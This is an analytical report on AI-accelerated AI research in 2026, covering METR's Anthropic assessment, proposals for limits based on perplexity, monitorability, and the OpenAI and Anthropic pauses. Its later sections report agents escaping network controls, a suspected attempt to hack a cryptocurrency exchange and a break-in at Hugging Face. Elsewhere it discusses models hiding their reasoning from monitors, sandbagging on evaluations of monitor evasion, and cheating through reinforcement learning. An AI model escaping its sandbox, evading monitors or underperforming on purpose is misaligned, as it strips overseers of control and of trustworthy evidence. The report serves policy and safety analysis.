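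Even if METR is right about the share, people were still doing much of the work. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding progress back.

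### From 80% to a factor of 1.7

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned METR's two estimates into one number. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. There are at least three ways to combine a doubling with an 80% share:

- **Adding.** The pace rose by 1.0, and AI contributed 0.8 of that. AI alone would have raised the pace from 1.0 to 1.8.
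- **Comparing with a world without AI's help.** Other factors contributed the remaining 0.2, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI then multiplied it by $2/1.2 = 1.67$.
- **Splitting the multiplier.** AI's factor is $2^{0.8} = 1.74$, and the factor for everything else is $2^{0.2} = 1.15$. Multiplied together, they give 2.

The last two both round to 1.7, so the published figure is consistent with $2^{0.8}$ but doesn't single it out. The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. This table splits the multiplier for different values of the overall speedup and AI's share:

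| Overall speedup | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The factor of 1.7 shocked the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speedup that large by November 2026. The result was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself thought the result should have been unsurprising, given what the companies had already said.

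Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

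Their methods give a range of dates. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model's inputs. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold AI speedup in November, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the forecast later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

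Most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, so they don't independently confirm one another. The group also published quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It reached no firm view on why its earlier model had failed, which is a good reason not to trust the exact dates. Despite this uncertainty, the recent pace would bring fully automated research much sooner than the group had expected, even with no further speedup.

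Other forecasts also changed, though many sceptics remained. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

### Did the doubling meet Anthropic's threshold?

METR's headline is worded much like Anthropic's earlier rule, which referred to two years of progress in one. METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. But Anthropic's original baseline ran from 2018 to early 2024, while METR's began in March 2024, after the old one ended.

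Against the older baseline, Anthropic probably passed the twofold threshold easily. After September 2025, the company's best score on Epoch's public index rose at 22.4 points per year, 2.7 times the industry's rate of 8.3 points per year before April 2024. This comparison leaves out the years before late 2021 and compares one company with a whole industry, but only a large error would bring the ratio below 2.

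The current rule is stricter. Progress must be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, a ratio that is about 1.7 in METR's central estimates. If AI's share is 80%, overall progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as before for AI alone to double it. Progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended earlier period. METR used an average instead, and noted that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 might have exaggerated the increase. If Anthropic's fastest qualifying period was 10% faster than that average, a ratio of 2.0 would fall to 1.8.

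Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the rule requires progress to have doubled compared with the past, with AI as a plausible cause, but omits the separate comparison with progress without AI. METR's central estimate is enough to meet the rule as she summarizes it. Its central estimates fall slightly short of the full rule, although its range of uncertainty easily includes values that would pass.

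The rule also counts expected acceleration, and further acceleration is plausible because METR found no bottleneck. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, relying partly on such expectations. That statement is easier to reconcile with METR's evidence than a claim that AI had already doubled the pace on its own.

Anthropic had been near the twofold threshold for months. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version of the same risk report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the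 leading indicators in that report.

No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate but gave readers little idea how close that estimate was to the threshold.

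### The redactions and Anthropic's response

METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these figures to check the attribution to AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might reach a different conclusion.

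Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who wants slower progress should take that reason seriously, because publishing a productive research method could speed up the whole industry, though it is also convenient for a company with valuable trade secrets. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

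Anthropic did not immediately comment when reporters asked about the assessment. McCandlish, who is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote on X that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He confirmed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster.

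That defence applies to publishing the evidence, but much less to showing it to a government or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts some redactions as a condition of it, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what meaningful independent evaluation would require. At a minimum, a second team would need to see the redacted measurements and repeat METR's attribution without knowing METR's result, because one team's guess of 80% is too uncertain to settle whether AI's own contribution has reached two.

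## Limits based on pretraining loss: OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate for Anthropic. Pretraining loss is a much simpler measure, because a developer can calculate it for every model it trains and publish it as a single number. OpenAI did this on November 22, 2026, and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Anthropic published its own figures twelve days later but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

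### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

The logarithm of this, log-perplexity, is the loss that pretraining minimises:

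$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Suppose the text is "dogs chase cats", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. The log-perplexity is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

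Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. An efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$, so the three words take 3, 2 and 1 bits. With a better predictor, the same sentence could take fewer than six bits. Pachocki believes that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such compressors on vast amounts of data, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

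### OpenAI's two posts

Pachocki wants to base limits on loss because he thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly from progress on compression. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki adds that the measure would work no matter how much of the development process AI had taken over. Developers would therefore not have to estimate how much AI had sped up development, which is the hardest part of applying Anthropic's threshold.

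Loss limits also hold up better than compute limits as training methods become more efficient. A developer with a more efficient method can stay below a compute limit for longer, but reaches a loss limit sooner. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, preferred loss to compute for this reason, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Developers also track loss throughout training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit instead of waiting for tests on the finished model.

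Pachocki proposes a form of gating. An industry standard would specify a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and the monitoring milestone developers must reach before crossing it. More limits would follow, each with its own condition.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. The only future values Pachocki mentions are log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, where he expects "further transformative capabilities". His proposal would not necessarily stop anyone there.

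On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, presented a broader version in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles (quoted in Downes, 2026): there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

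Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that shares human goals. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This goes further than Pachocki's post, in which better monitoring would be enough to justify the next step.

They also recommend perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is awkward for setting a limit relative to people. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so no value of loss marks human-level ability. OpenAI would need some other measurement to tell how far ahead of people a model was.

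Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes thinks the post is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh a judgement of a first proposal for an industry agreement, and several OpenAI employees said that the company was not yet making a specific proposal. But it is accurate for now, because neither post obliges OpenAI to stop at any level of loss.

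OpenAI wants shared rules because a cautious developer would otherwise fall behind, and it says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't propose a provisional number for others to debate. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out more bluntly that Altman runs one of the companies responsible for the speed.

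### A sharp bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published figures for 13 base models it had tested on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. It had long considered this code a good test because the code has never been public, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff joked that a model *is* its loss on the company's codebase.

Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 45%. This four-year gain is more significant than it may sound, because many tokens in a program are either trivial or nearly impossible to predict, and most of the remaining improvement has to come from the difficult ones in between.

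The decline was very uneven. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had little advantage over GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold speedup, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, beginning in February 2026, with an unreleased OpenAI model left out of the fit. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

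At 0.022 a year, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years. At 0.156 a year, it would take less than eight months, and OpenAI would reach the edge of Pachocki's window around the middle of 2027. In that case, developers would have very little time to agree on a limit, choose a milestone and reach it.

### AI research, a backlog or a measurement error

One explanation is that AI has started to speed up pretraining research. The timing fits METR's conclusion that AI had become the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration by October, though METR attributed much of the initial speedup to other causes. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027. If most of AI's contribution is still to come, AI may not explain a bend that began in February 2026.

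The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used compute it couldn't use well before. gw considers this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

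Rough arithmetic supports gw. Each further drop in loss of the same size normally takes a larger multiple of compute, which is why METR would have expected the decline to slow. If every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts loss by 11%, roughly as early studies of language models found, going from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about ten times the compute, and going from 0.80 to 0.70 requires a further 14-fold increase.

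At the growth rates in Anthropic's baseline (4.2-fold a year from raw compute and 2.8-fold from better algorithms), a loss of 0.90 should fall by about 0.10 in a year. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year before 2026, so the slow period needs explaining at least as much as the fast one. The recent pace is about seven times the pre-2026 pace but only about 1.5 times the expected one. The 11% figure may not hold for OpenAI's code, but it would have to be far off for the years before 2026 to look normal.

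Anthropic's loss curve is also consistent with OpenAI having had a backlog. Techkoll reports that METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI research assistance were the main cause of the faster falls at both companies, you might expect their curves to bend in similar ways, although the companies could have started to benefit from it at different times.

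The third possibility is that the bend comes partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are another source of error. Suppose the logarithms for a whole file add up to 900. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and 0.80 if it splits it into 1,125, even though the model predicts the file equally well in both cases.

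OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. This would make progress in the flat years look smaller than it was and the later fall look steeper by comparison.

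The training data may matter more. Because the test set is all code, a developer that trained on more or better code could lower its model's loss without making the model much better at predicting other text. Similarly, Patel and Han had trained their own models on different data, so they chose to compare them by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed dataset. OpenAI could address this by publishing loss on several kinds of unseen text.

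The next few models should help distinguish the first two explanations. The decline should slow once the backlog is gone if OpenAI was working through one, and continue or speed up if AI is the cause. The difference matters less for setting a first limit. A steady decline of 0.156 a year would take OpenAI from 0.80 to about 0.64 in a year, and the scaling assumption above would take it to about 0.71. Even under the mundane explanation, OpenAI would be close to Pachocki's window by late 2027.

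### Kaplan's case against a loss limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve from the first Claude model onwards, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit: it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit could push them towards a more dangerous kind of training (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

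His evidence for the first drawback is strong. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 is about a month's progress at the old pace, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

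These examples come from the period when developers were first scaling up reinforcement learning, so they probably show pretraining loss at its least reliable as a measure of capability. Loss and capability have moved together more recently. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. But a limit has to work for the training methods developers would turn to once it applied, and pretraining loss would not reflect progress made through reinforcement learning.

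Developers normally want their models to do well on a test, but a loss limit would give them a reason to manipulate the score to look worse. Suppose a developer makes its base model spread 10% of its probability over random tokens. The correct token would typically get nine tenths of its former probability, so log-perplexity would rise by up to $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. That increase would hide roughly all of OpenAI's progress in 2026, and the developer could reverse the change afterwards with simple arithmetic.

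An auditor who could inspect the model would catch something that crude. Subtler changes, such as leaving certain kinds of code out of the training data, would be harder to prove. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. A secret test set would help, because developers would not know which text to do badly on.

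Even honest developers can't yet compare their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as a test set, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, and only loosely. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word. This lowers its loss per token, so a common limit that ignored the difference would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right about the tokenizer, since developers could report loss per character, but agreeing on the test set would be harder because developers with different training data would favour different kinds of text.

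Kaplan's third drawback is that developers who reached the limit could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards results. A model can learn to get those results in ways nobody intended, such as cheating on the task. So a loss limit might lead to models that are equally capable but less trustworthy.

How far developers could get this way is uncertain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A limit could therefore slow developers down by leaving them with the less efficient method. But o3's gain over GPT-4o shows that this method can produce large improvements.

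Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" also allows for a limit on reinforcement learning. Such a limit would answer much of Kaplan's objection, but OpenAI would have to specify the other measurements, which would probably be harder to agree on than loss.

A loss limit would also let a software overhang build up. Suppose developers held loss at 0.75 for a year while their methods became three times as efficient. Under the scaling assumption used above, they could train a model with a loss of 0.71 as soon as the limit was lifted, without any more compute. Lorica and Stein-Perlman both raise this problem, and Stein-Perlman prefers caps on research compute for that reason. The overhang matters less if monitoring has improved enough by then to handle the jump, but any plan for a loss limit has to account for it.

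### Anthropic's alternative measures

Kaplan wants to combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This list at least partly answers a complaint Mowshowitz made four days before Kaplan's reply, that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

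The list overlaps with measures Anthropic had already proposed for public reporting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessors, so that they can monitor figures like these.

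Kaplan's measures are closer than loss to what people fear. He says he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a measure of AI research acceleration bears directly on that risk. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was far less precise than a loss score. Loss is also harder for a model to fake. A model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitors could deliberately do badly, whereas loss is calculated from the probabilities the base model gives to ordinary text.

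Developers would also have to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in a year, independent of the others. If crossing any one limit stops development, the chance of an unnecessary stop is 27%. If all three must be crossed, the chance falls to 0.1%, but a developer could continue through a real danger by keeping one measure below its limit. Stopping when either a loss limit or a limit on overall capability is crossed would cover the reinforcement-learning gap but cause some false alarms.

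### Why other measures show no break in 2026

If OpenAI's pretraining improved several times faster in 2026, its models' capabilities should have improved faster too. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's version, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in the trend at that time. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a possible explanation in a research note, which Techkoll describes.

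Kaplan's figures show the size of the mismatch. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the capability score rose by 10 points. If later reductions in loss raised the score at the same rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Epoch's record has been rising by about 15 points a year. The two indexes differ, but not by enough to explain that gap. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points must have come from improvements outside pretraining, or later reductions in loss raised the score at a much lower rate.

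Kinniment and colleagues suggest that a model's performance depends on the quality of its base model and on how effectively it uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem in writing. OpenAI's models have relied on these in different proportions over time. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores combine the two effects. Suppose better use of tokens adds 13 points in one year and a better base model adds 2, while the next year better use of tokens adds 5 and a better base model adds 10. The index rises by 15 points in both years, even though the base model's contribution has grown fivefold.

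This explanation fits the history well. As nostalgebraist noted, OpenAI's capability scores started rising faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Its loss was nearly flat at the time. In 2026, loss fell quickly while the capability trend stayed about the same. But the explanation works only if the gains from using tokens shrank just as the gains from pretraining grew, which would be something of a coincidence. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's view.

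Someone could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same small budget of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should break from their earlier trend in 2026. If there is no break, the fall in loss may have added little practical ability, or today's benchmarks may be too easy to measure the gain.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of loss. OpenAI can match abilities to points on the curve in hindsight. Stanciuc lists fluent conversation first, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. But nobody used the curve to forecast when a model would become an expert hacker.

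Pachocki largely concedes this. He writes that he doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and that "we may not be testing for them today." He treats this as a reason to use a general measure, since a test for a specific danger can't detect one nobody has thought of. That is a good argument for being careful as loss falls, but it doesn't help anyone choose between limits of 0.75 and 0.70.

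The same objection applies to compute thresholds and capability indexes, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at $10^{26}$ FLOP either. Loss has the further problem that the abilities at a given value change over time. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses but very different abilities, because OpenAI had learned to get much more out of a base model. A limit that was safe when developers agreed to it could therefore become unsafe without anyone crossing it.

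Developers could respond by advancing in small steps and testing at each one. At 0.156 a year, a step of 0.02 takes almost seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old pace. If testing a model and deciding what to do takes about a month, as Anthropic has aimed for, that leaves less than three weeks to fix anything the tests uncover. Small steps would limit how far developers could go before someone looked for a dangerous ability, though one could still appear suddenly within a step.

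### Why monitoring comes first

Both OpenAI posts make monitoring the first condition for going further. Developers currently depend heavily on reading what models write while they reason. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a second model can find it. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them.

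Lower loss could plausibly make models harder to monitor, because a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, while a weak one has to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. OpenAI's research on monitorability, which Pachocki cites, found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining. By December 2026, frontier models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, and they had become better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed.

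This makes loss more useful for Pachocki's purpose than Kaplan's figures suggest. o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o, but much of its gain came from long written reasoning that a monitor could read. A similar gain from better pretraining might leave a monitor less to read. If METR's note is right, OpenAI's progress shifted in 2026 from longer reasoning to better pretraining, and the capability indexes did not show the shift. Loss could therefore be a reasonable warning sign that monitoring of written reasoning is failing, even though it is a poor measure of overall danger.

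The milestone is still vague, since a successor to today's monitors could exist and work badly. Experiments like METR's suggest how to make it more specific. In tests described in a February progress report, METR (2026) had one model review another's actions and flag any sign that the second model was pursuing a task besides its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. A milestone would therefore have to name both the monitor and the kind of model it must catch.

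The milestone would also have to specify two error rates. For example, a monitor might have to catch 95% of hidden tasks while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest ones. If a company's agents did 100,000 tasks a day and ten of them were hidden attempts at sabotage, the monitor would catch nine or ten of those and raise up to 1,000 false alarms for people to review. A company could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, so a milestone that specified only one rate would be easy to meet.

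Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will be able to soon. A monitor that passes every test may still fail against a model that recognises the tests. If nobody can get that evidence, developers who took the milestone seriously might have to stay at the limit for a long time, while those who wanted to continue would push for an easier milestone. OpenAI and its competitors would have to agree on the error rates, and on who measures them, before any of them reached the limit.

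## The slowdowns of 2026 and what set them off

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while AI companies were still debating which limits to adopt. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks. The reasons they gave were escaped agents, a capability threshold and unfinished safety work. Neither cited a measured rate of progress.

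### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders can confirm more about the July break-in than about the pause that followed. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and reported it to law enforcement. The length and scope of the pause are known only from OpenAI's own statements.

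OpenAI reported that in late July it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. When OpenAI published the details on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour.

OpenAI has given somewhat different explanations of the cause. Soon after the break-in, Altman said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But in August the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). In its written statement, OpenAI cited the break-in, early evidence that its unreleased Astra model was very good at hacking, and rapid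 progress in its internal research.

That last reason concerns speed. At a press briefing the same day, Pachocki said OpenAI expected its models to improve much faster than before and was putting more weight on safeguards for that reason, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report gives no figure or baseline from him, so it is unclear at what rate of improvement OpenAI would have carried on.

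The separate August pause on Astra had a much clearer trigger, the model's possible Critical rating for hacking. It covered only work that did not meet stricter security controls. Astra had not been involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. This supports OpenAI's account of the delay, though not its assessment of the model.

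*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some Chinese commentators worry AI companies could use "paused for safety" to explain away disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't tell the difference. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The company says its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors, which would be expensive if the aim were only to hide a bad run. But that figure comes from OpenAI itself, and the suspicion shows why a pause without outside verification does little to reassure competitors.

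### The September pause

The new safeguards failed within about five weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and again paused training of its most advanced models. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also stopped all inference for its most capable models, meaning nobody was running them, even for tests.

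The research firm Transluce separately said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article came out, so it was unclear whether the company had disclosed the full extent of the problem.

OpenAI set a condition for resuming instead of a date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and then have people attack the system again to look for other gaps. This is more specific than most of the conditions in the safety frameworks. But OpenAI again judged for itself whether it had met the condition, and it had already tested its defences this way during the summer pause. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably resumed at least some of the work by then.

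### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's slowdown is the main exception to the pattern of pausing after something goes wrong. On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

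Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair with respect to the commercial cost, but the safety benefit of six weeks is modest. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, and Anthropic could keep improving its methods while it waited.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future models' capabilities. This deployment lag is about a twentieth as long as the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested. If such a model arrives every two months, capability researchers go without the newest one for a little under a quarter of the time. The wait is probably more useful for testing the model before it influences its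 successors than for slowing progress.

The US government also slowed some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These restrictions, like Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview in April, were responses to what the models could do. They all limited access without stopping development.

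### Did a measured rate set off any of them?

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Break-in, Astra's hacking ability, fast internal progress |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work without stricter security | Until the work met the new standard | Possible Critical rating for hacking |
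| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of the most capable models | Until OpenAI had fixed and retested its controls | Agent's escape |
| Anthropic, revealed in November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time for security and alignment work |

None of these companies said it was slowing down because progress had passed a stated speed. Incidents set off OpenAI's September pause and, at least in large part, its July one. A level threshold set off the Astra pause.

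Anthropic's delay comes closest to being a response to the rate of AI progress. The company told investors on November 10 that it had met its rate threshold, and Amodei revealed the delay less than three weeks later. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required roughly this once the threshold was met: a delay to secure the weights. But the current rule didn't require one, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary precaution. Anthropic's measurements may well have influenced the decision without triggering it.

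It makes sense that incidents are more likely than rates of progress to stop work. After an agent escapes, the company has a specific fault to repair and can resume once it has done so. Nobody can work out what to repair, or when to resume, from a finding that progress has doubled in speed.

Incidents are also poor triggers because a company may not notice them, and the first serious one may be too severe to recover from. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in.

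### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known earlier call for a slowdown, an open letter published in March 2023 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, used GPT-4 as its trigger. It asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused.

The letter set its threshold at "more powerful than GPT-4" but didn't specify how to measure power. Models had clearly passed GPT-4 on time horizon by 2024, but GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely ahead of it on pretraining loss. A company that wanted to keep training could have argued for whichever measure suited it.

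*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses triggered by dangerous-capability tests, notes that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents did not have to define "sufficiently", which made it easier for them to agree.

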